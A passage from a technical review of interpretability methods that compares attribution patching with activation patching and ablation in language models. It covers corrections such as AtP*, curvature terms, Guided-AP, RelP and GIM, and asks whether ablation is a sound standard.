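AtP* deals with these using GradDrop, which runs a separate backward pass for each layer. Each pass sets the gradient through one layer's contribution to zero, so the estimate leaves out every route through that layer. GradDrop then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. It subtracts one because dropping the component's own layer removes its whole effect.

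Suppose the component in our example is a neuron in layer 3 of a ten-layer model, and its indirect effect passes only through layer 7. Dropping layer 7 gives an estimate of 10, dropping layer 3 gives zero, and dropping any of the other eight layers leaves the estimate at 0.1. These estimates add up to 10.8, and dividing by 9 gives 1.2, close to the true effect of 1. In a 36-layer model, the same calculation would give only 0.38, still almost four times the original attribution. Because GradDrop uses absolute values, the result doesn't show whether the component supports or opposes the output.

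Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation caused the false negatives by dividing each component's direct effect by its total effect. This ratio is 10 in our example. The median was 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. The three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between two or more indirect routes.

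### What AtP* gained

Kramár and colleagues judged each method by how quickly it would lead a researcher to the most important components. The researcher starts at the top of the estimated ranking and patches the components one by one. They measured the number of forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest true effects, plus the compute used to make the estimates. With a perfect ranking, the researcher would need only K patches. A single false negative can make the search very long, because the researcher has to patch everything ranked above it.

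This test used four Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. Ordinary attribution patching beat all the alternatives, including patching components in random order or in groups, and AtP* did better still. For attention components on the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that attribution had underestimated most. The search took less compute when it had to find only 90 per cent of the top components, which indicates that the remaining false negatives were a small minority.

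The Barcelona and Beijing prompts differ only in the facts that matter, which could make them unusually easy for a linear estimate. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patched between pairs of unrelated texts. Attribution patching and AtP* were only somewhat less effective on those pairs.

GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged effects over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, they recommend ordinary attribution patching for neurons and recomputing the attention weights for attention components.

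AtP* can still miss components, so the AtP* paper also describes a way to bound the size of a missed effect. The method sets aside the components with the highest estimates and patches random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, it compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. If the effects of different components roughly add up, this comparison gives an upper bound on the component's own effect, at a chosen confidence level.

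These results concern how the components were ranked. Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether the estimates were the right size, and they didn't count false positives, because patching the top-ranked components would reveal them. They also tested neurons and attention components, not SAE features. AtP* looked notably worse on one task when they patched in the opposite direction, inserting values from the normal prompt into a run on the altered one. They had no satisfactory explanation for the drop.

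### When the slope changes along the way

Attribution can also overestimate an effect when the output responds strongly to the first part of a change and weakly to the rest. Syed and colleagues saw this in a small model that completes docstrings, the text that documents a Python function. They studied edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, and estimated the effect of replacing the value on each edge with its value from a corrupted prompt.

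Syed and colleagues gradually changed the value on the edge with the highest attribution and recorded the logit difference. The difference rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Attribution assumes that the steep initial slope holds over the whole change, so it predicted too large a rise. The same happened on two other edges with large errors. All three edges came from the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent each token and its position at the start of the network. The researchers suggest that a mixture of two embeddings is an input the model would never normally receive, which may explain the unusual curve.

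Over all the edges, attribution and activation patching had a correlation of about 0.52 (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so an extra unit of attribution went with about half a unit of true effect. Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

The slope alone doesn't establish overestimation, however. In an ordinary regression, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.52 and a slope of 0.531, that ratio is about 1.02, so the attributions and the true effects varied by almost the same amount. We would expect a slope near one half from estimates that have the right spread but many individual errors. The gradual changes are better evidence of overestimation, but only for the three edges Syed and colleagues examined this way.

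### A weak correlation but a good circuit

Despite the low R², the method was good at finding circuits, the small sets of edges that carry out a task. Syed and colleagues tested it on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out. They ranked all the edges by absolute attribution and checked how well the top edges matched the known circuit at every possible cut-off. Attribution beat ACDC, an automated method that removes edges one at a time using activation patching, on two of the tasks. A version of ACDC that measured KL divergence did better on the third.

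Both results can be true because finding a circuit requires only that its edges rank above the others. Suppose a model has six edges:

| Edge | In the circuit? | True effect | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 7 |
| 4–6 | No | 0 | 0 |

Attribution is exactly right for every edge except the third, which it overestimates by a factor of seven. This error alone reduces both R² and the slope of the best-fitting line to 0.21. But the three edges with the highest attributions are still the three in the circuit.

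R² measures how well attribution matches activation patching, while the circuit test measures how well it matches circuits that people had identified. Attribution can therefore do better than ACDC on the circuit test, even though it only estimates the patching effects that ACDC measures directly. Syed and colleagues caution that the human-identified circuits are imperfect. On the docstring task, using attribution to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest worked better than attribution alone.

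### SAE features at different depths

Marks and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for SAE features, using SAEs they had trained on the attention outputs, neuron outputs and residual stream of all six layers of Pythia-70M. They took 30 inputs such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer noun, "managers". They plotted the linear estimate against the exact effect for individual features and error terms at particular tokens.

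Attribution generally agreed well with ablation, for error terms as well as for features. The main exceptions were the output of the first layer's neurons and the residual stream in the early layers, where attribution underestimated the effects. Marks and colleagues significantly improved these estimates with integrated gradients, using the slopes at ten points between the old value and the new one.

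An early feature has more nonlinear steps between it and the output, so the output's slope with respect to that feature has more chances to change. Early features also tend to represent particular words. Removing one may change what many later components receive, and some of those components may be saturated. The large errors in the docstring model also came from the start of the network, but attribution overestimated those effects. Attribution is therefore more likely to misjudge early features, but it can err in either direction.

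The test used a very small model and one grammatical task. Results from larger models suggest that factors other than depth also affect how accurate attribution is. In the ablation tests by Guo and colleagues, for example, attribution correlated far better with the measured effects in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B.

### What later work has changed

In 2023 and 2024, researchers suspected several causes of the remaining errors, including layer normalisation. Nanda called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" and recommended treating the number it divides by as fixed when computing the gradient. Kramár and colleagues worked out when this would help in a simplified model that only normalises a vector. Fixing the divisor generally reduces the error when the new vector points more than 60 degrees away from the old one, but often increases it when the two are close. Removing one feature out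 of a few hundred usually changes the whole vector only slightly, so fixing the divisor would probably make attribution less accurate.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested the suspicion about normalisation more directly by comparing three versions of GPT-2 small: the original, one fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation, and one fine-tuned with normalisation still in place. Attribution patching on the residual stream was no more accurate without normalisation, so some other nonlinear operation is likely the main cause of the errors in that model.

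Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to nonlinear operations later in the network. They argue that corrections at the component itself, including the one in AtP*, are therefore incomplete. This fits the difficulty with SAE features, whose influence passes through many later attention heads and neurons.

Changes in attention may also matter less in some experiments than the Pythia results suggest. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that 90% of the effect of replacing a whole internal state remained when the attention weights were frozen. Little of the effect in that case depended on the weights changing, so saturated attention could explain only a limited part of any error. The paper notes that the accuracy of the linear estimate is still an open problem.

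### Why agreement varies

The type of component matters partly because it determines the size of the change. Kramár and colleagues expect attribution to work better for small components, such as neurons and single heads, than for whole layers, because the effects of small components are closer to linear. A feature's contribution at one token is also small unless the feature is unusually active, but the error term can be much larger.

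The estimate sometimes works even for large components. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and patched the residual stream in the part of each model that generates movements. Attribution patching closely tracked activation patching in one model, GR00T N1.7, but not in the other, π0.5. The models differ in how instructions reach the part that generates movements, but they also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show why attribution patching was accurate in only one of them.

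The size of an edit to a feature depends on the replacement value. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on one prompt and 4 on another. Patching the second value into the first prompt changes the activation by 1, while setting it to zero changes it by 5. Attribution could be accurate for the patch but not for the ablation if the slope of the output with respect to the activation changes between 4 and 0. Good agreement between attribution and patching on similar prompts is therefore weaker evidence of attribution's accuracy for zero ablation than for patching.

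Where an attribution error arises determines whether it changes the ranking of features or only the size of the estimates. Suppose the output is the log-probability of "Spain", to which the model gives a probability of 0.99. One feature adds 3 to the logit of "Spain" and another adds 6. The log-probability is near its maximum, so its slope with respect to the logit is only 0.01. Attribution multiplies each feature's contribution by this slope, which gives 0.03 and 0.06. Ablating each feature separately lowers the log-probability by 0.17 and 1.61. Both attributions are far too small, but they are in the right order because both features act through the same logit and their contributions are multiplied by the same slope.

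In the earlier attention example, the softmax was saturated for the stronger feature but not for the weaker one, so attribution ranked the weaker one higher. Using a logit difference instead of a log-probability avoids saturation at the output but not inside an attention head.

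## What does each measure cost, and how can attribution be made more accurate?

A 20-token prompt with up to 300 active features at each token has up to 20 × 300 = 6,000 feature-position pairs. Ablating each pair separately takes up to 6,000 forward passes on top of the normal run. Attribution takes the normal run and one backward pass, which needs roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so the total is about three forward passes. A full set of ablations on this prompt therefore takes up to about 2,000 times as much computation as a full set of attributions.

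Researchers can shorten the reruns by reusing results that ablation doesn't change. If the SAE describes the middle of the model, the first half of the layers don't need to be rerun, so each rerun takes half the compute of a full forward pass. Ablating a feature also can't affect earlier tokens, so researchers can store the results for those tokens and recompute only the rest, which on average is slightly more than half the prompt. With both changes, the 6,000 reruns take about as much compute as 1,600 full passes.

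Batching lets a graphics processor run many copies of the prompt together, each with a different part of the model altered, which saves time but not computation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed batched activation patching on Gemma-2-9B. Patching each of the 14,336 neurons in a layer took between 53 and 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task, while attribution took about 0.3 seconds. Patching was therefore 190 to 430 times slower, rather than thousands of times slower. At that rate, covering all 42 layers would take roughly 40 to 90 minutes for a single prompt.

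Ablation's disadvantage in computation shrinks when a researcher is interested in several outputs. Each rerun produces every logit, so the same 6,000 reruns give the effects on any contrast, while attribution needs another backward pass for each new word. Attribution still requires less computation unless the researcher studies a great many words.

### Ablating a shortlist

The usual compromise is to ablate only the features with the highest attributions. Ablating the top 100 takes 100 reruns instead of 6,000, but it misses any feature whose attribution is too low to make the list because of saturation or cancellation.

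How many neurons to check depends on what the results are for. In the Gemma-2-9B experiments, checking the neurons with the largest attributions found nearly all of the ten most influential ones. Getting accurate values for the whole layer was much harder. Zhang and colleagues found that attribution alone had a total error of 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of the total effect. To reduce this to 1 per cent, they had to check 32 neurons on a task about verb agreement, 2,416 on a task about names and 5,664 on a task about facts. Many of those checks only confirmed estimates that were already good, because a large attribution doesn't imply a large error.

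### Using slopes from the whole path

Attribution would equal the ablation effect exactly if it used the average slope of L between zero and the feature's activation, instead of the slope at that activation. If s(a) is the slope when the feature's activation is a and nothing else has changed, then

ablation effect = ∫₀ᶠ s(a) da = f × (average slope between 0 and f)

Summing a slope over an interval gives the total change, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrated gradients estimates the average slope by sampling it at several points.

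Feature C in the made-up model contributed 3 × min(1, C) to L. Its activation was 3, but its attribution was zero. The slope of L with respect to C is 3 between C = 0 and C = 1 and zero from there to C = 3, so the average slope is 1. Multiplying this by the activation of 3 gives the correct ablation effect of 3. Ten evenly spaced samples from C = 0.3 to C = 3 include three below 1, so they give an average slope of 0.9 and an estimate of 2.7.

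Integrated gradients along a feature's own path, with ten samples, takes ten forward and ten backward passes per feature, whereas ablating the feature takes one forward pass. It is therefore a slow way to estimate an effect that a researcher could measure directly. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten samples for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days of processor time per task, and call this infeasible. Patching every head takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, and they needed those results anyway as the reference for their other estimates.

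Moving all the features towards zero together takes much less compute. Ten points then need ten forward and ten backward passes in total, however many features there are. But the resulting scores don't estimate the effect of ablating each feature alone. Suppose L = P × Q, with P = 2 and Q = 3, so that L = 6. Ablating either feature brings L to zero, so each has an ablation effect of 6. When both move together and have a fraction t of their activation left, the slope for P is 3t, which averages 1.5, and the slope for Q is 2t, which averages 1. The scores are 2 × 1.5 = 3 for P and 3 × 1 = 3 for Q.

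The two scores add up to 6, the effect of removing both features, because the joint path divides the combined effect among the features. Separate paths give the effect of removing each feature alone. Plain attribution already gives that effect exactly here, 6 for each feature, so the joint path would make the estimates worse. If the features don't interact, as in the made-up model with A, B, C and D, the joint path gives the correct ablation effect for each.

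Some researchers average the slopes at only the two ends of the path. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, used this shortcut to find the parts of a model that handle a task. They relied on an earlier finding that it works about as well as integrated gradients when two prompts differ only in small, relevant ways. The shortcut would no longer miss feature C, whose slopes at the two ends are 0 and 3, but it would give an estimate of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 instead of 3.

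### Adding the curvature

Another correction, which Zhang and Wang propose for attribution patching, adds back the first term that attribution drops from the Taylor series. This curvature term is −½fᵢ²(dᵢ · Hdᵢ), where the matrix H describes how the gradient changes. The remaining error grows with the cube of the change in the activations.

H has about 17 million entries in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but the correction doesn't require the whole matrix. We write v for the feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ.

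1. Run the model and one backward pass to get the gradient g, and keep a record of how g was calculated.
2. Take the dot product g · v, which is the attribution.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number, treating v as fixed. The result is the vector Hv.
4. Take half of v · Hv and subtract it from the attribution.

In the attention example from the previous section, a sadness feature supplied a score of 8 to a saturated attention head. Its attribution was 0.04, although its ablation effect was 1.76. The curvature term adds 0.16, which raises the estimate to 0.20. This is five times the original attribution but still only about a ninth of the true effect, because the slope keeps growing as the score falls.

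A multi-step version handles this by dividing the change into equal parts and recalculating the slope and curvature at the start of each. Five steps give an estimate of 1.84 in the attention example. Doubling the number of steps doubles the computation and, in theory, cuts the bound on the remaining error to a quarter.

Zhang and Wang found evidence that most of the error arises in later parts of the network, not in the neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own and almost unrelated to it, with a correlation of 0.04. If the activation function caused most of the error, a simple formula using the neuron's own curvature could correct the estimate without a second backward pass. Applying this correction produced errors above 750 per cent, far worse than no correction. The model adds the contribution of a feature in the residual stream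 to the others, so the feature has no curvature of its own and all the error in its attribution comes from later layers.

### A warning sign for bad estimates

Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the attribution to get a reliability score, where a higher score means a less reliable estimate. In the attention example, the score is 0.16/0.04 = 4, so the omitted curvature term is four times as large as the estimate.

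In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the attributions that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of those had errors that large. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which attributions to check than which to reject.

Like attribution, it can't separate C from D in the made-up model. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite when the attribution is exactly zero, which would flag both features.

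### Errors before and after

Zhang and Wang's main tests used attention heads on three tasks. In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researchers altered the prompt by swapping a name. In the year task, the model has to give a war an end date later than its start date. In the fact task, it completes facts. In the year and fact tasks, the researchers replaced one token in the prompt with a random one.

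They took the five heads with the largest patching effects and divided the average error on those heads by the range of the true effects. The table gives a selection of the results, in per cent:

| Model and task | Attribution | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, own path, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
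| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

Five steps removed most of the error on the name task in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, the change was too large for a single step, which overshot and more than doubled the error.

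The correction helped little on facts, where attribution had been least accurate. Using more points may not help either. Integrated gradients along a head's own path should approach the exact effect as the number of points increases, but on Pythia-410M's name task the error was 17.3 per cent with 10 points and 18.5 per cent with 35. Something other than a curved path probably causes part of the remaining error, but the results don't identify it.

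The correction looks much better for a typical component than for the most influential ones. Across all attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median relative error fell from 7.4 to 0.8 per cent. In all the models tested this way, the median fell by 72 to 90 per cent for heads and by 56 to 67 per cent for neurons measured before their activation function. But most heads have small effects, and researchers usually care more about the five with the largest effects.

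Zhang and Wang also tried replacing values with zero, as ablation does, rather than with values from another prompt. On GPT-2's name task, this raised attribution's median error from 4.9 to 13.2 per cent, as one would expect if zero is a larger change. The correction reduced these errors to 0.9 and 2.2 per cent respectively. On Pythia-410M, however, attribution's median error was lower with zero (9.4 per cent) than with values from another prompt (13.3 per cent).

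### A head that attribution ranked too low

The correction could help a shortlist include important heads that attribution underestimates. For example, a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 detects repeated words, such as the second "John" in the name task. Its effect under activation patching was 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Its attribution was only 0.174, which ranked 27th, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 heads by attribution would have missed it.

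The one-step correction raised the head's estimated effect to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. The estimate was still little more than half the true effect, but it was high enough to put the head on the shortlist. The head's reliability score of 1.32 had also indicated that the attribution was doubtful. The correction increased the number of true top-20 heads among the 20 highest estimates from 19 to 20.

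### The test on SAE features

In an appendix, Zhang and Wang applied the correction to SAE features in the residual stream of GPT-2 small. They tested about 2,500 features in each of two layers, using the name task with 50 prompts. The correction reduced the average error by 82 per cent in one layer and 86 per cent in the other.

But attribution had very little error to remove. Before the correction, its correlation with patching was at least 0.9996 in both layers, whereas its correlation with ablation in Claude 3 Sonnet was about 0.81. GPT-2 small is a much smaller model, and swapping a name may change most features less than setting them to zero. The test therefore shows that the correction can work on features, but not that it would fix errors as large as those in Claude 3 Sonnet.

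### What the correction really costs

To save computation, Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the components with high reliability scores. On GPT-2's name task, they report that a threshold of 0.1 gave 97 per cent of the full correction's gain with 28 per cent of the computation. On Pythia-410M, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, a threshold of 0.3 selected 7 to 19 per cent of the components, and correcting those reduced the median error by only 10 to 30 per cent.

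The figure of 28 per cent can't include the computation needed for the scores. Each score contains the same curvature term as the one-step correction, so once a score has been calculated, correcting the estimate takes only a subtraction. Selecting components saves computation only with the multi-step correction, where each extra step needs new passes.

The claim that one extra backward pass is enough to correct every component has a similar problem. Zhang and Wang describe moving all the components together and reading each correction from a single product, but that product also contains the interactions between components. In the example with L = P × Q, neither feature has any curvature of its own, so the right correction is zero and attribution is already exact at 6. The joint product would subtract 3 from each estimate and give 3, as the joint path did.

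Excluding the interactions requires a separate second backward pass for each feature, which takes at least as much compute as ablating the feature. Zhang and colleagues later found that one product with H in Qwen3-8B took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because they ran the products one at a time and the patches in batches of 16.

On a layer of Gemma-2-9B, the one-step correction took about 19 seconds for 256 neurons. Spending 1.3 to 2.6 seconds patching the neurons with the largest attributions left less error. The five-step correction took 169 seconds for the same 256 neurons, longer than patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer. These times depend on the hardware and the code, but they make the correction hard to recommend when a researcher can rerun the model instead.

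### Learning from a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, uses some of its reruns to measure attribution's errors. On a single prompt, these errors often have the same sign for many neurons, so a small sample can be used to estimate roughly how much to add to the other neurons' scores.

Suppose a researcher patches five neurons and finds that their true effects exceed their attributions by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90. The median error is 0.03, so the researcher adds 0.03 to the attribution of every unpatched neuron. The mean error, 0.20, would be a poor choice because a single neuron determines most of it.

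In the main experiments, Guided-AP made 256 exact measurements per layer. It made 64 of them on a sample spread evenly over neurons with small, medium and large attributions, and the other 192 on the neurons with the largest attributions. Compared with using the same time to measure only the neurons with the largest attributions, this reduced error by 17 to 26 per cent on Gemma-2-9B and by 11 to 24 per cent on two larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

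The spread of the sample matters because the neurons with the largest attributions evidently have errors unlike those of the rest. When the researchers instead took the median error of these top neurons and applied it to the others, the total error rose in eight of nine settings and almost doubled on Gemma's name and agreement tasks.

Guided-AP can also use errors measured on some prompts to correct estimates on others, because attribution's error for a given component is often similar across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured 1,600 effects of attention heads on 50 prompts, averaged each measured head's error, and added that average to the head's mean attribution on 100 new prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error in the estimated mean effects by 75 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 79 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured fewer than a fifth of the heads and left the estimates for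 the others unchanged.

The same procedure increased the error by 52 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B's name task and had no clear benefit on agreement. The researchers had measured each head mainly on prompts where its attribution was large, so its average error there may not have been typical. Where the correction did help, they project that it would save as much computation as it required after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For a shorter study, patching the components with the largest attributions was better.

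They leave SAE features to future work. A single token has only a few hundred active features, so 256 reruns could measure most of their effects exactly and leave little to estimate. Guided-AP would be more useful for the 6,000 combinations of feature and token in a whole prompt. Learning across prompts could be difficult, because many features are active on too few prompts to reveal a consistent error.

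### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Two other methods keep attribution's low compute requirements but change how the gradient passes through certain operations. RelP, short for relevance patching, treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants. It fixes the attention weights and the number that normalisation divides by, as attribution graphs do, and also changes the slope of the activation function.

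Many recent models use an activation function called SiLU, which multiplies its input z by a number σ(z) between 0 and 1. At z = 2, σ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary slope at that point is 1.09, so attribution predicts that removing the whole input will lower the output by 2 × 1.09 = 2.18. RelP treats σ as fixed at 0.88, which makes the slope 0.88 and the predicted drop 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. This matches the true drop, because the output is zero when the input is zero.

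RelP is less accurate for a feature that supplies only part of the input. If a feature contributes 1 to an input of 2, removing it lowers the output by 1.03. Attribution predicts a drop of 1.09 and RelP predicts 0.88, so the ordinary slope used by attribution is more accurate here.

RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two varying numbers. Suppose a feature supplies both numbers, 2 and 3, so removing it lowers their product from 6 to 0. The ordinary gradient gives a fall of 12 because it includes the full product once for each number, and halving it gives the correct 6. If the feature supplies only one of the numbers, the ordinary gradient already gives the correct 6, and halving it gives 3.

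The rules therefore help in some cases and harm in others, and only experiments can show whether they help overall. *RelP* (2025) compared the method with attribution patching on 100 prompts from the name task in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. RelP's estimates were closer than attribution patching's to the results of activation patching, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of the neuron layers.

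In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used RelP to find circuits of individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The task was verb agreement, and the output was the logit difference between the singular and plural verbs. They kept the neurons with the highest scores and replaced all the others with their average activations. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the normal logit difference, and replacing only those neurons removed almost all of it. RelP did better than integrated gradients and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

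The gain was smaller for SAE features. RelP slightly improved circuits made from SAEs on the outputs of the neuron layers, but didn't improve those made from SAEs on the residual stream. These tests also evaluate whole sets of components, so they don't show whether RelP gives accurate values for individual components.

Arora and colleagues then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP gave 257 neurons high scores, and the researchers sorted 23 of them into six groups with descriptions such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

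GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) addresses a problem its developers call attention self-repair. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes how the softmax can make the gradient vanish even for influential attention scores. Suppose a head attends equally to two words that carry the same information. If one word's score falls, the head attends more to the other, and its output stays the same. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, even though the head depends on the two words together.

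GIM adjusts the gradient through the softmax, keeps the normalisation divisor constant, and rescales the gradient. Its developers report the best circuit-finding results at the time, but say they don't yet have a deep theoretical understanding of why each change helps.

GIM usually estimated the effect of a single component less accurately than plain attribution did. When Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five most influential heads, GIM increased it on 12 of 13 tasks. On the name task, the error rose from 18 to 55 per cent for GPT-2 and from 20 to 31 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Self-repair may explain this. If the head in the example loses one of its two words, its output stays the same, so zero is the right estimate for a single ablation. A method that raises this estimate may be better at finding everything the head relies on, but it no longer predicts the effect of removing one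 part.

In a smaller test in the same paper, which covered components in general on Pythia-410M, GIM did reduce the relative error, from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent for heads and from 35 to 31 per cent for neurons. So GIM may improve the estimates for ordinary components while distorting those for the most influential ones.

### The methods compared

The table gives the number of passes needed to estimate the effects of n components on one prompt. The percentages in the last column show how much each method reduced error compared with plain attribution. They come from different models, components and measures of error, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

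| Method | Passes needed | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 1 forward, 1 backward | None |
| Ablating every component | n + 1 forward | All, by definition |
| Attribution, then patching a shortlist of m | m + 1 forward, 1 backward | 6–35% on Gemma-2-9B neurons |
| Integrated gradients, own path, 10 points | 10n forward, 10n backward | 7–82% for the top five heads on nine tasks |
| Integrated gradients, joint path, 10 points | 10 forward, 10 backward | Not comparable, because it estimates a different quantity |
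| Curvature correction, one step | 1 forward, n + 1 backward | 4–92% for the top five heads on 13 tasks, but error doubled on another |
| Curvature correction, five steps | About 5n forward, 10n backward | 6–84% for the top five heads on 13 tasks |
| Guided-AP on one prompt | 257 forward, 1 backward for each layer | 33–49% on Gemma-2-9B neurons |
| Guided-AP across prompts | 1 forward, 1 backward, after 1,600 exact measurements | 75–79% on facts, but error rose by 52% on one name task |
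| RelP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Closer to patching in the models tested |
| GIM | 1 forward, 1 backward | Error for the top five heads rose on 12 of 13 tasks |

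## Is ablation itself a sound standard?

Ablation is a fair test of attribution's estimates, but it is a less reliable measure of a feature's importance, though researchers often use it as one. The ablation effect also depends on the value that replaces the feature's activation, how the rest of the model responds, and which SAE defined the feature.

### What to put in the feature's place

Zero is only one possible replacement. Mean ablation replaces a value with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the value from another random prompt. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) add optimal ablation, which replaces the value with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average over a task's prompts. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

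Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a value can harm a model's predictions. Deletion removes information that the original value carried about the prompt, while spoofing adds false information. The new value may lead the model to treat the prompt as a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the model's other activations and give later layers inputs unlike any in training. A researcher who wants to know what a part contributes cares only about deletion.

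Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, because none of their replacement values depends on the prompt. Optimal ablation does the least harm of the four because it uses the constant that minimizes harm. Resampling can't do less harm, since its harm is an average over many constants, which is never lower than the harm of the best one. Any extra harm from the other three must therefore come from spoofing.

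On the name task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median attention head or neuron layer did 33 per cent as much harm as mean ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 11 per cent as much as zero ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, about nine-tenths of the harm from a typical zero ablation came from feeding the model an unusual value.

Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of the parts with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a part's value with its value on the same sentence with different names and so avoids most clashes. Zero ablation agreed least, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

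These figures are for heads and neuron layers, whose outputs may never be close to zero. An SAE feature, by contrast, is at zero on most tokens. To see why this matters, suppose the harm equals the square of the change in the value. We compare a neuron whose output is 4, 5 or 6, equally often, with a feature whose activation is 5 on one token in a hundred and zero on the others. The average harm is:

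| Replacement | Neuron | Sparse feature |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25.67 | 0.250 |
| Resample | 1.33 | 0.495 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.248 |

With this measure of harm, the mean is also the optimal constant. Setting the neuron to zero does almost 40 times as much harm as setting it to its mean, while setting the feature to zero does only 1 per cent more harm than setting it to its mean.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes the problem for neurons by putting all replacement values on one scale. A dose of +1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between two classes of prompt, and −1 swaps the classes. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 for one class and 4 for the other. On a prompt from the first class, a value of 5 is a dose of 0. Zero ablation, which sets the output to 0, is a dose of −5, far beyond the −1 that swaps the classes.

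The case for setting a feature to zero is weaker when the feature is active on all the prompts of interest. In a set of questions about capital cities, a feature for capitals might have an activation near 5 every time. Zero ablation then measures everything the feature contributes, while mean ablation measures only the effect of how far its activation on a given prompt differs from the average.

Setting a feature to zero can also create an unusual combination of features, even if zero is a normal value for each one. In the question about Kobe Bryant's state, ablating the California feature leaves the Lakers and Los Angeles features in place. The model may rarely produce that combination itself, so part of the effect could come from the unusual combination rather than from the loss of the California feature.

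Optimal ablation, which replaces a part's value with the constant that changes the predictions least, can't measure the part's effect on a single prompt. The best constant would be the original value, so every part would have an effect of zero. The constant has to be chosen using a set of prompts, and the measured effect then depends on the set.

Zero ablation gives the exact change in the output when the feature's contribution is removed on a given prompt, but some of that change may not reflect lost information. Attribution can estimate the effect of any replacement value, so the choice of baseline is separate from the accuracy of the linear estimate.

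### Two features that do the same job

Single ablation can miss a feature completely if another feature does the same job. Suppose an output depends on two features, E and F:

L = 3 × min(1, E + F)

Both activations are 1, so their sum is 2 and L = 3. Removing either E or F lowers the sum to 1, which leaves L at 3. Each feature therefore has an ablation effect of zero, but removing both lowers L to zero, an effect of 3.

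Attribution is also zero for both features, because a small change in either activation leaves the sum above the ceiling. The two measures agree perfectly, but a researcher who relied on them would discard the only two features that support the output. Agreement between attribution and ablation therefore doesn't rule out this kind of error.

Single ablation can also count the same effect twice. In the earlier example with L = P × Q = 6, removing either feature lowers L by 6. The two effects add up to 12, but removing both features lowers L by only 6.

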